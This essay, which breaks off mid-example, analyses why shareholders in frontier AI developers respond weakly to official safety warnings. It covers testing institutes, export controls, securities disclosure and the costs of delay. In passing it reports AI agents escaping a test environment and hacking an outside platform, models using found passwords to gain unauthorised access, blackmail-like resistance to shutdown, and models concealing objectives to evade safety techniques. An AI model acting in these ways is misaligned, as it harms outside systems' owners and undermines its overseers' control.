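# Why investor pressure on frontier AI developers responds weakly to safety warnings

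## Investors, official warnings and the steps between them

Frontier AI developers are companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX (which owns xAI). The American and British governments each run an institute that tests these models for serious dangers, such as whether a model could help someone attack a power grid or make a biological weapon. Neither institute can forbid a model's release.

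Suppose an official evaluator tests a model a month before its launch and reports that it is dangerous. The developer is free to launch it anyway. But the developer's shareholders have money at stake and, collectively, some influence over its managers. Would they ask for a delay?

It is reasonable to think that investors would press AI developers to act on safety warnings. Shareholders in a drug company do not want a medicine that leads to lawsuits and a recall, and a model that contributed to a catastrophe could cost its developer far more. If this is right, a country might manage with good testers who have no power to block anything, because investors would do it instead. The opposing view is that investor pressure responds only weakly to safety warnings, so a tester without legal powers mostly gives advice.

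### What the testing institutes do

The Biden administration created the American institute in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025 and the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in 2026. "Super intelligence" is the president's preferred term for AI. The institute is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency.

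CAISI mainly tests models under voluntary agreements with developers. NIST's May 2026 press release, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Staff had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that nobody outside had seen. Developers often provide a version with its safeguards weakened or removed, so that testers can measure capabilities that the safeguards would otherwise hide. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings. NIST described what follows a bad result as "voluntary product improvements" and a clearer understanding inside government.

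The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), part of Britain's science and technology department, does similar work and is also not a regulator. According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), the American centre gets $10 million a year, about one-eighth of UK AISI's budget.

An official risk finding is a statement by a government body, usually after testing, that a model poses a serious danger. Some findings are published. In late 2024 the US and UK institutes jointly published test results for a version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and for OpenAI's o1, and in 2025 the US institute published a critical evaluation of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Other findings go directly to the company. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes how both institutes attacked early versions of the filters that protect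 its Claude models against jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model past its safeguards. The testers found a range of vulnerabilities, before and after deployment, and the company's engineers used the results. Anthropic later chose to write about this, though it probably had no duty to, since the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the early testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency.

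Less of this is now made public. By November 2026 the American centre had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its reports on how safely particular systems performed. Members of Congress had been asking why the reports stopped since August. Two former officials told the Associated Press, in a story that ABC News carried, that the centre had also grown closer to the White House, with staff now reporting informally to one of its offices. Critics fear that officials will soften findings to suit the industry; others think that being near the president could bring the centre more money and attention. The centre still publishes some work. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), from 24 November, invites public comment on a draft about measuring uplift, the extra ability that a person gains by using a model. But the draft is guidance on how to test, and an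 investor deciding whether to worry about a given model needs the results.

### Who can delay a release

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It provides for a voluntary framework in which developers may give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. Under section 3(c), nothing in that part of the order authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The Congressional Research Service notes that a developer may decline to take part, the criteria may be too narrow, and the review may be too short to find anything.

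Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* notes that the order divided testing among several security organisations, including the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency, instead of putting the civilian testers at CAISI at the centre. The benchmarks for cyber capability are classified. The administration finalised the framework in August but did not release it, according to CBS News' September report, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. It was still secret in mid-October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, complained that outsiders could not tell which models it covered.

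But on 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter putting its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, under export controls. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the controls covered every location outside the United States and all foreign persons. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. The company complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no specifics of the security concern. The government had acted after learning of a report in which researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's large shareholders, described a way past Fable 5's safeguards. It lifted the controls on 30 June.

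OpenAI then had a similar experience without any formal order. At the government's request, it launched GPT-5.6 on 26 June as a limited preview for a small group of partners, and it received approval for a broad launch in July. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* treats the two episodes as de facto licensing without explicit authority from Congress. Conner wrote both this piece and the October article, so they represent one person's view. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank with quite different politics, made the same diagnosis in *What Should Be Done* (2026).

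"De facto licensing" seems a fair description of what happened that June, but it is an odd sort of power. Export law exists to keep sensitive goods away from foreigners, and it stopped Americans from using Fable 5 only because Anthropic could not tell who was American. A developer that could check might have kept its domestic customers. The power also belongs to the Commerce Secretary, not to the testers. The public learned the testers' verdict on the repaired safeguards from Anthropic, the company under examination. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that CAISI researchers agreed the safeguards were "extraordinarily strong".

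The clearest statutory power is in the European Union, where the AI Act allows the European Commission to ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and to fine a provider that refuses. Under the Act's timetable, enforcement began in August 2026. The power covers only the European market, and developers do not need the Commission's approval before a launch. In the United States, Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems* describes a proposed bipartisan bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security shut down systems it judged capable of catastrophic harm. Anthropic has itself asked for a power to block unsafe deployments, provided that the process is statutory, transparent and based on technical facts.

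As of December 2026, an American developer that receives a bad test result has no legal duty to wait, but a cabinet secretary might find a way to make it wait, and the chance of that is hard to estimate. This possibility complicates any study of shareholders, because an investor who gets nervous after a finding may be afraid of the danger or only of a ban.

### The investors

"The shareholders" covers people with very different reasons for holding shares.

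Founders and staff know the most about their company's models and often have most of their wealth in its shares. Venture funds invest their clients' money in young private companies and generally have to sell within about ten years, through a listing or a takeover. Sovereign funds, which invest for a state, can wait longer than venture funds, and their governments may also want a connection with a leading developer. Singapore's GIC and the Qatar Investment Authority have both invested in Anthropic.

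A strategic investor holds a stake in a developer and also does business with it. Microsoft partly owns OpenAI and sells it computing, and Amazon and Google do the same with Anthropic. Google is also a developer itself, so it supplies and partly owns one of its rivals.

Public shareholders are anyone who buys shares on a stock exchange, including pension funds, index funds and individuals. They became much more important in 2026, when SpaceX listed in June and Anthropic in November. Revell (2026), in *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*, reported that Anthropic's initial public offering overtook SpaceX's as the largest ever, and that Anthropic set aside up to 20% of the shares on offer for individual investors.

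| Developer | Status in December 2026 | Main kinds of holder |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | Private; filed confidentially to list by June 2026 | OpenAI Foundation (the nonprofit that controls it), strategic investors, venture and sovereign funds, staff |
| Anthropic | Listed on Nasdaq since 19 November 2026 | Founders and staff, strategic investors, venture and sovereign funds, public shareholders |
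| Google | Listed, through its parent Alphabet | Founders, staff, public shareholders |
| Meta | Listed | Founder, staff, public shareholders |
| SpaceX (owner of xAI) | Listed since June 2026 | Founder, staff, earlier private investors, public shareholders |

Owning shares and having votes are different things, and at several of these companies most of the votes belong to founders.

The listings are also a reason to distinguish official findings from developers' own warnings. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO*, pointed out that both companies published alarming papers, released stronger models and filed to go public within the same two weeks. By September their chief executives were telling the United Nations that frontier models were dangerous and needed independent testing before release. ABC News (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm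 on AI safety*, asked what the companies and their investors stood to gain from such talk. The warnings may well be sincere, but an investor can reasonably take a developer's statement that its product is dangerously powerful as a claim about how good the product is, which is harder to do with a government tester's finding.

### Voice and exit

Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), a book by an economist, describes two ways that firms and other organisations find out they are getting worse. Customers or members can leave, which Hirschman called exit, or stay and complain, which he called voice. An unhappy shareholder has the same two broad options. Exit means selling the stake or declining to invest more, and voice means trying to change the company from within by voting, talking to management or suing.

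A complaint carries more weight when the person making it could credibly leave, but when leaving is easy, those who care most about the problem tend to go first, and the organisation loses its best critics. Something similar could happen with AI risk. An investor who is alarmed by a test result and sells must find a buyer, who will usually be less alarmed. The company loses no cash, because the money passes between the two investors. The sale affects managers only if enough people sell to push the price down, which makes the managers' own shares worth less and new capital more expensive. Refusing to join a private company's next funding round is a more direct form of exit, because it withholds money from the company itself.

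### The four steps

For a warning to turn into pressure, an investor has to get through four steps.

1. The investor learns of the finding, before the launch and in enough detail to know which model it concerns and how serious it is.
2. The investor expects to lose more from release than from delay. What counts here is the investor's own loss. Harm that falls on strangers enters the sum only if the investor cares about them, or if a court or a regulator sends the company the bill.
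3. The investor has a means of pressure, such as votes, a board seat, a contract or the next cheque.
4. The investor uses it. This does not follow from the third step. A campaign against management costs money and goodwill, and the other shareholders get the benefit without paying, so each has some reason to let another go first.

Pressure can fail even when each step has a reasonable chance of success. If an investor has an 80% chance of passing each step after passing the one before, the chance of passing all four is 0.8⁴, or about 41%. With a 50% chance at each step, it is about 6%. These percentages are invented, and real ones would vary a lot between a founder and an index fund. But a developer has many investors and may need to hear from only one of them, if that one is large enough.

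### What would show that the response is not weak

The claim that investor pressure responds weakly to safety warnings is empirical and could be false. It means roughly that few shareholders ask for a delay after an official risk finding, and that those who do seldom get one. A natural comparison is how the same investors react to bad commercial news, such as a missed revenue target.

The strongest evidence against the claim that investor pressure responds weakly to safety warnings would be a record of large shareholders asking a board to postpone a model because of a government test, followed by a postponement that managers had not already planned. One such case would show only that investors sometimes respond, so refuting the claim would take a few, at different companies. Funding contracts that released money only after a model had passed outside tests would also count against it, as would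 safety resolutions that won a large share of the votes not held by insiders. At the listed developers, another sign would be a negative abnormal return after a safety finding, meaning a fall in the share price beyond what the overall market's movement explains. The finding would have to come without a ban, because a fall after something like the June export controls could reflect lost sales.

Investors' public silence after a warning is hard to interpret. A large shareholder can call a chief executive without leaving a public trace, and managers who expect such a call may postpone a launch before it comes. Sometimes investors also have nothing to ask for because the developer has already acted. In September 2026, for example, an OpenAI spokesperson told the Associated Press that the company had already paused training of its most advanced models. The informative cases are those in which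 a developer knew of an official finding and planned to release the model anyway, and its investors knew this too.

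## What shareholders learn from a warning, and whether they can sell

Suppose government testers tell a private developer in March that the model it plans to release in April could help an amateur break into a water company's control systems. The developer's founders, directors and some of its staff will know about the finding. Whether the other shareholders hear of it depends mostly on what they signed when they bought their shares.

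### Information rights at a private developer

An American private company has no general duty to tell its shareholders how the business is going, so large investors bargain for information rights, a contractual promise of regular reports. The National Venture Capital Association publishes a template that many startups adapt. It gives "major investors", who hold more than an agreed number of shares, annual and quarterly accounts, a budget, and the right to visit the company and question its officers. The company can withhold trade secrets and can refuse to share anything with an investor that is a competitor.

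These reports cover finances, so an investor with the standard rights would see that cloud spending had doubled, but could ask for a test report only if they already knew it existed. OpenAI keeps its agreements with investors private, and its largest backers may well have negotiated more than the standard rights.

Smaller holders have to rely on the law of Delaware, where both Anthropic and OpenAI are incorporated. Section 220 of the state's General Corporation Law lets any stockholder inspect a company's books for a proper purpose, such as investigating suspected mismanagement. Since a 2025 amendment, this right has mostly covered formal documents such as minutes, accounts, and papers the board received in connection with its decisions. A test report that never reached the board would probably not be covered. The stockholder also needs some basis for suspicion. If the company refuses, the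 stockholder has to sue, which can take months, and the model in the example launches in weeks.

People who buy through pooled vehicles are even worse off. A special purpose vehicle (SPV) is a company set up to hold shares in a single startup, so that many people can each invest a modest sum. The developer's register lists only the SPV as the holder of those shares. The investors have a contract with the SPV's manager, who may have no information rights to pass on and may have bought from another SPV rather than from the developer.

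California's SB 53, a transparency law that took effect in January 2026, gives everyone a little more information. When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessment and describe the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. But these disclosures come at launch, too late for a shareholder who would have asked for a delay.

Amazon's own researchers told it early about the hole in Fable 5's safeguards, but few shareholders employ people who can find such flaws. Sometimes the developer itself is slow to learn of a problem. In Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), four nonprofits allege that OpenAI took days to discover that hundreds of its AI agents had escaped their test environment in July and hacked an outside platform.

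### Why a private sale sends little signal

An investor who does hear of the finding may want to sell, but private shares usually come with transfer restrictions. The holder needs the company's consent, and the company or its existing investors often have a right of first refusal, which lets them buy the shares on the terms an outsider has offered. OpenAI warned in August 2025 that it would not recognise transfers made without its written consent, including through special purpose vehicles.

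Employees mostly sell their shares in tender offers, which the company organises at a time and price it has agreed with the buyers. In October 2025, for example, current and former OpenAI employees sold about $6.6 billion of shares at a price that valued the company at $500 billion. An employee who became worried about safety the following month had to wait for the next sale.

Even when a worried holder manages to sell, the price may not move. Private companies have no daily share price, only the price from the last funding round and some thin trading on specialist marketplaces. Short selling, in which a pessimist borrows shares and sells them, hoping to buy them back more cheaply, is also rare because hardly anyone lends private shares. *Risk, Uncertainty, and Divergence of Opinion* (Edward Miller, 1977) shows that if investors disagree about what a share is worth and the pessimists cannot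 sell short, the optimists set the price.

Without short selling, a safety warning can persuade most investors that a company is worthless and still leave its share price unchanged. Suppose a company has 20 shares, and 100 investors would each buy one at the right price. Rank the investors by how much they would pay. The top 20 end up with the shares, and the price lies between what the 20th and the 21st would pay. If a warning then persuades investors 22 to 100 that the company is worthless, the price stays the same. With short selling, those 79 investors could borrow shares and sell them, which would increase the supply, and the price would have to fall until it attracted more buyers.

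Private developers have some proxies for a share price. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, noted that prediction markets lowered their valuation of Anthropic by about 4% in response to its third-quarter revenue, before it had listed. Shares of SoftBank, a large investor in OpenAI, fell in June 2026 on news that OpenAI might delay its listing. Both were reactions to commercial news, though a sufficiently alarming safety finding might have a similar effect. A fall in SoftBank's shares also mostly affects SoftBank. OpenAI's managers see no change in the value of their own holdings until somebody negotiates a new funding round.

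### What a listed company has to disclose

Before selling shares to the public, a company must file a prospectus with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The prospectus must include "risk factors", the main things that could make the investment go badly. After listing, the company files quarterly and annual reports, and it must report certain events, such as a change of auditor or a material cyberattack, within four business days. The SEC did not write that list of events with government tests of AI models in mind.

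Companies that breach these duties can face two kinds of liability. Under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, buyers can sue over a registration statement, the filing that contains the prospectus, if it misstates a material fact or omits one that the rules required. They do not have to prove that the company meant to mislead them. Rule 10b-5 covers false and misleading statements at any other time, but investors suing under it must show intent or recklessness.

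Neither rule requires a company to publish everything investors would like to know. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court held that pure silence does not violate the part of Rule 10b-5 about misleading statements, although a half-truth does. A developer that publishes nothing about its outside testing is therefore legally safer than one that announces good results from one institute and leaves out bad results from another.

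### Would a confidential test result count?

What companies must tell shareholders depends largely on whether a fact is "material". Under the Supreme Court's test in *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976), a fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would see it as significantly altering the "total mix" of available information. For events that may not happen, *Basic v. Levinson* (1988) added that materiality depends on how probable the event is and how large its effect on the company would be.

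Suppose a developer worth $1 trillion gets a bad safety result, and there is a 20% chance that the government responds by delaying the model for a month, which would reduce the company's value by 3%. The expected loss is 0.2 × 3%, or 0.6%, which is $6 billion. A one-in-a-thousand chance of a disaster that wipes out the company adds 0.1%, or another $1 billion. These numbers are made up, and courts do not apply a fixed threshold, but a reasonable investor might well want to know about an expected loss of $7 billion. The calculation leaves out the disaster's harm to other people because the legal test concerns what matters to an investor.

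In this example, most of the materiality comes from the possible ban, not the danger. Before June 2026, a company could have argued that an adverse finding from a body with no powers had little commercial importance. That argument is harder to make now that the government has forced Anthropic to switch off two models.

Drug companies offer the closest precedents, since they too receive private feedback from government scientists. In *Matrixx Initiatives v. Siracusano* (2011), the maker of a cold remedy had received reports that users were losing their sense of smell, and it argued that the reports were too few to be statistically significant. The Supreme Court ruled that the reports could still be material. In *Tongue v. Sanofi* (2016), the US drug regulator had privately told Sanofi that it was concerned about how the company was running its trials, but Sanofi continued to express optimism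 in public. Investors sued after the regulator initially rejected the drug. A federal appeals court ruled for the company because its optimism did not conflict with the information it had left out.

A confidential test result looks more like the Sanofi case. A listed developer could probably keep it private, as long as it said nothing that contradicted the result. But if the result was material, the developer and any insiders who knew of it could not sell shares without disclosing it first. Some findings could not be disclosed at all, because CAISI's agreements allow classified testing and SEC rules keep classified information out of company filings.

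### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic (2026) confidentially submitted a draft prospectus to the SEC on 1 June, as American rules allow. The public version followed on 26 October, so regulators could read about the company's risks almost five months before investors could.

Until then, outsiders had only incomplete information. *Anthropic's S-1*, a reconstruction by Augment, a marketplace for private shares, relied on company announcements, investor materials that had reached the press, and a SpaceX filing that disclosed a large contract with Anthropic. None of it was audited. Anthropic had already raised tens of billions of dollars, but PitchBook (2026), a financial data firm, still listed two fairly basic facts as unknown: whether the founders would control the company, and whether the Long-Term Benefit Trust, the body that elects most of its directors, would keep its status.

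Risk factors filled 93 of the 335 pages in Anthropic's published IPO filing, compared with 38 of more than 250 in SpaceX's, according to *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026). *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) puts Anthropic's risk factors at 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's IPO filing.

Some of the disclosures are specific. Anthropic reported that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during cybersecurity evaluations. One used a password it had found to get administrator access, then collected more credentials, changed system settings and opened an individual's personal information. The company said it had found no evidence of the models pursuing goals beyond their assigned tasks or trying to evade oversight. It also told investors that AI models, its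 own included, had shown behaviour resembling blackmail, including attempts to avoid being shut down.

Lawyers have a good reason to put real incidents in a filing like this, because a company that describes a danger as hypothetical after it has already happened risks being sued by shareholders. In 2018 Google found a flaw in its social network, Google+, that had exposed users' private data for about three years. Its parent, Alphabet, then told investors in two quarterly reports that its risk factors had not materially changed. A federal appeals court allowed the resulting shareholder suit to go ahead in 2021, and Alphabet later settled for $350 million.

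Other passages bear on how far investors can trust any test. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports Anthropic's warning that its models had become better at getting round some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result". *Anthropic’s IPO statement* (Carpenter, 2026) quotes another warning, that the company might notice a sharp acceleration in its own development only after it had happened. Shareholders would then learn of it even later.

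Anthropic gives investors a less definite answer about when it would hold back a model. The company conceded that its success depends on having the best models, and that their capabilities may advance faster than its safety measures. In September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had written that developers must improve their models more slowly. Mowshowitz, a blogger who writes about AI safety, read the prospectus to mean that Anthropic will not do this alone. It will admit embedded outside evaluators, but the rest of the plan has to cover the whole industry. On his reading, Anthropic also expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to get its AI to improve itself. This reading would reassure a shareholder worried about costly unilateral delays.

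On 2 November, an amended filing added a statement that Anthropic might "imminently" meet a threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own rules for managing dangerous capabilities (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). The threshold is "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI", and reaching it could trigger extra safety requirements. A private company could have kept this kind of warning to itself, but investors had it 17 days before the shares began trading.

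Anthropic told investors that a serious incident at any frontier developer could bring a public backlash and sweeping new rules for all of them. Its shareholders therefore have some stake in how careful OpenAI is, but no say in it. The prospectus also covers Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, which began after the company refused to let the military use its models for all lawful purposes, including mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and a divided appeals panel upheld the designation in September. Anthropic warned that it could lose customers over the dispute however the courts rule. An investor could reasonably conclude that caution is a business risk too.

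### Too much about risk, or too little?

In *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors* (2026), Bhaskar Chakravorti, a dean at Tufts University, objects that the filing presents harms only as possible costs to Anthropic and does not count the harm to everyone else. He proposes a second document, a "Public Risk Statement", and draws on a register of 103 AI risks that he compiled with Oxfam. His examples include a person in the Netherlands whom a fraud algorithm wrongly flagged, a Polish doctor who became less skilled after relying on AI, and a Kenyan worker whose job labelling toxic text was traumatic.

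This description is accurate, but it describes what a prospectus is meant to do. Some of the examples are also a stretch, because the Dutch algorithm belonged to the government and the Kenyan labelling work was for OpenAI. More seriously, better disclosure under the present rules would not fix the problem he describes, since it would not make Anthropic pay for harm to outsiders.

Mowshowitz complains that the filing plays down the danger "quite a lot". It mentions existential risk only briefly and treats alignment mostly as an ordinary engineering matter, and he thinks it also understates Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. Mills called these the wildest risk factors in the history of stock market listings, and they are extreme compared with those in other prospectuses, but they are mild compared with what Anthropic's own leaders believe. Nolan notes that Amodei has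 put the probability of AI destroying humanity at between 10% and 25%, while the prospectus says that AI "could pose" such a risk. Companies do not normally attach probabilities to their risk factors, but the difference between "could" and "10% to 25%" is large for an investor.

Risk factors also serve partly as legal protection. A company is harder to sue over something it warned about, so lawyers tend to include everything, and investors can learn little about how worried the managers are from the length of the list alone. No official checks the contents against the models. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries the standard notice that neither the SEC nor any other regulator has ruled on the document's accuracy or adequacy. Buyers still put in $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

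### Lawsuits

Shareholders do not yet seem to have brought a securities suit over a frontier developer's safety statements. The lack of suits is only weak evidence that the statements are accurate. Investors who sue under Rule 10b-5 have to show that a misleading statement caused them a loss, usually by pointing to a fall in the share price when the truth came out. They also have to show that they relied on the statement. In a liquid public market, courts presume that buyers relied on the price and so, indirectly, on the statement, but buyers of private shares must each prove that they relied on it. Until this year, most shareholders in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were in that position.

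Plaintiffs other than shareholders brought the existing suits. The four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under California's unfair competition law a week before Anthropic's listing. CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech* (2026) reported that they accuse the companies of knowingly building technology that poses catastrophic risks. They want a court order, not compensation for investors. Two months earlier, ABC News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) covered a suit accusing four developers of unlawfully agreeing to slow down. Boards therefore face legal risk whether they continue development or agree with competitors to slow it.

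Chakravorti points out that Anthropic warned investors that its public statements about AI risks "may be used against us in litigation". If they are, other companies will write less about these risks.

### OpenAI's postponed listing

On 11 September 2026, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told *Fortune* that the company would not go public that year. *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year* (Ma, 2026) quotes him calling it "an ill-advised moment" given "everything happening with safety". He wanted time for safety and alignment work and for industry and governments to cooperate. He also defended OpenAI's complicated structure, saying the company must be able to make decisions "not obviously in the interest of our business and our shareholders". *OpenAI delaying IPO amid AI safety concerns, Sam Altman says* (Berkowitz and Phifer, 2026) quotes him as "happy to be able to do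 that as a private company".

Safety was at least the third explanation given for a 2027 OpenAI listing. Stan (2026) pointed out in *Sam Altman rules out an OpenAI listing in 2026* that 2027 had been the expected year since June, when Altman was reportedly holding out for a $1 trillion valuation. Before that, when the question was whether the company was ready, the finance chief had told staff that OpenAI would list in 2027 or sooner. Ma adds that SpaceX's shares had dropped after an initial jump and that markets were volatile. The postponement is therefore poor evidence that safety concerns changed anything, although, as Stan says, the safety reason may still be true.

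Altman's general argument is still plausible. A private company can delay a model without explaining a missed forecast to analysts three weeks later, and OpenAI did pause some training that September. But the argument assumes that public shareholders would object to a delay, so Altman, who runs a leading developer, evidently does not expect them to ask for one.

The evidence is firmer for the argument against private ownership, which is that it hides risks. Anthropic's listing made public its audited accounts, a list of model incidents and a warning about its own safety threshold, with legal penalties for misstatements. Listing may also restrict a company less than Altman implies. Anthropic's founders kept just over half the votes on ordinary matters, so public shareholders cannot outvote them on whether to delay or release a model, and an alarmed shareholder's main option is to sell.

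Dina (2026), in *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’*, reported that Anthropic's staff, the shareholders who know most, could sell only 10% of their shares on the first day of trading.

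## What a delay costs when a valuation rests on winning a race

Take a shareholder who has learned of a bad test result and cares only about money. This shareholder should prefer a delay when

p × L > C

where p is the chance of harm that the delay would remove, L is what shareholders would lose from that harm, and C is what the delay costs them.

p is the reduction in the chance of harm, which can be much smaller than the chance itself. If a model has a 5% chance of causing a disaster when released today and a 4% chance after three more months of work, p is one percentage point. So a finding that comes with a specific fix should persuade a shareholder more easily than a scarier finding with no known fix. L is also smaller than it looks, because under limited liability shareholders cannot lose more than their shares are worth. But even a large p × L may not exceed C, which is very large for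 the leading developers.

### Twenty-five times revenue

OpenAI ended November 2026 with annualised revenue of about $50 billion, according to *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (EconoTimes, 2026). That month, investors reportedly put money into the company at a valuation of $1.25 trillion (Deutscher, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*, 2026), about 25 times its annualised revenue.

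Anthropic's multiple is about the same. Its shares closed at just over $97 on their first day (Stan 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). CBS News put the company's value at more than $2 trillion when the price briefly touched $114.99, so the closing price implies a value of roughly $1.7 trillion. Third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, or $68 billion at an annual rate.

Suppose investors buying at these prices want a return of 12% a year for ten years, and that each company then keeps a quarter of its revenue as profit and is worth 25 times that profit. OpenAI would need annual revenue of about $620 billion by then and Anthropic about $850 billion, compared with about $400 billion for Alphabet in 2025. Both developers would have to increase revenue by 29% a year for the whole ten years. They are growing much faster than that now, and Amazon managed about 28% a year between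 2008 and 2018, but Amazon started from only $19 billion.

Profit margin matters as much as growth. If several developers sell about equally good models, they will have to compete on price. With a margin of 10% instead of 25%, Anthropic would need revenue of $2.1 trillion. A shareholder who paid $97 is therefore betting that Anthropic will stay far enough ahead to charge more than its costs.

Still, investors do not seem to expect a single winner. They value OpenAI and Anthropic at about $3 trillion combined, which would be strange if they expected one of them to be worthless soon. The second-place developer would presumably still have a good business, with thinner margins.

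### Computing that must be paid for anyway

A compute commitment is a contract to buy a fixed amount of computing capacity over several years. Anthropic disclosed $895.4 billion of purchase and lease commitments in its amended prospectus, 13 times its annualised revenue. That total excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion of estimated computing payments, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026). Randall (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI IPO paths diverge as firms sound alarm bells for civilization*, cites a report that Anthropic agreed to $517 billion of the commitments in the 11 months to August.

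Anthropic owes these payments whether or not it delays a model, so strictly speaking they are not part of C. But they mean that a delay saves little. Unlike a carmaker, which can order less steel when it postpones a new car, a developer that postpones a model still pays for the computers it reserved to run it, so nearly all of the lost revenue comes out of profit.

If Anthropic paid its $895 billion in equal instalments over ten years, it would owe about $22 billion a quarter, more than its entire third-quarter revenue. The real payments probably start lower and rise as new data centres open. The plan therefore works only if revenue arrives roughly on schedule.

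Some factors reduce the cost of a delay. Existing models keep selling, and the developer can use spare computers for training or safety testing. Developers can also end some contracts early. Anthropic's May 2026 contract with SpaceX, at $1.25 billion a month until 2029, originally let either side leave with 90 days' notice, according to inter.capital's *Meet the Father of Claude*. Mowshowitz calculates that Anthropic had $131 billion in cash even before its listing, enough to cover almost six of those hypothetical quarters with no revenue.

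OpenAI has less room to delay. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* gives OpenAI's reported results for 2025 as $13 billion of revenue and $34 billion of costs, with close to half of those costs going to Microsoft. A company that spends more than it earns depends on its next funding round, so it has to show investors what they want to see before they will put in more money.

### How fast customers leave

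Business customers mostly reach a model through an application programming interface (API), a connection that lets their software send it requests. Switching to a rival's model can require changing only a few lines of code, although a careful customer will want to test everything again.

In practice, few customers switch suppliers. Menlo Ventures, a venture firm that has invested in Anthropic, surveyed businesses for its *2025 Mid-Year LLM Market Update* and found that 11% had changed supplier in the previous year, while 66% had moved to a newer model from the same supplier. But over roughly a year and a half, OpenAI's share of business use fell from 50% to 25%. Both findings can be true if existing customers tend to stay and new spending goes to whichever model is best at the time.

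The third quarter of 2026 looks similar. Anthropic's revenue grew by 47%, compared with 144% the quarter before (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). OpenAI's revenue grew by about 50% (Blake, 2026, *OpenAI Valuation Nears $1.4T as Revenue Hits $10B*). Mowshowitz thinks relative model quality was one cause, since users disliked several of Anthropic's Opus models and OpenAI's Astra impressed people. Others blamed the season.

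A few months with a weaker product seem to have slowed Anthropic's growth, though 47% in a quarter is still extraordinary. A three-month delay would probably not drive away most of a developer's customers, but shareholders worry about slower growth because the valuation depends on growth.

### The next funding round

OpenAI's autumn fundraising gives some idea of what happens when a private developer falls behind its forecasts. In early October it was seeking $30 billion at a $1.4 trillion valuation, with annualised revenue apparently near $70 billion (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI valuation could reach $1.4tn in a $30bn bridge round*). The revenue figure then came down to $50 billion, partly because of different accounting, and EconoTimes reported that the quarter was running nearly 20% below internal projections. In November OpenAI raised $11 billion at a lower valuation than it had first wanted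 (Ehsan, 2026, *OpenAI Just Raised $11 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation*). In December it extended the round, which was by then $20 billion (Pritchard, 2026, *OpenAI Struggles to Close Its $20 Billion Round*).

The lower price costs existing shareholders relatively little. An investment of $30 billion buys 2.1% of a company valued at $1.4 trillion before the investment, and 2.3% of one valued at $1.25 trillion. The difference is worth about $3 billion, which is small for a company of this size. It is much worse to raise less money than planned while the computing bills stay the same. The company must then borrow, renegotiate its contracts or buy less computing for its next model, which could put it further behind.

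These were commercial disappointments, but if a safety delay left OpenAI's revenue short of the forecast, investors deciding whether to join the round would see the same numbers.

### A worked example

All the figures in this example are illustrative. A developer is worth $1,500 billion, and a three-month delay to its next model would reduce its value by 4%. C, the value lost to the delay, is then $60 billion.

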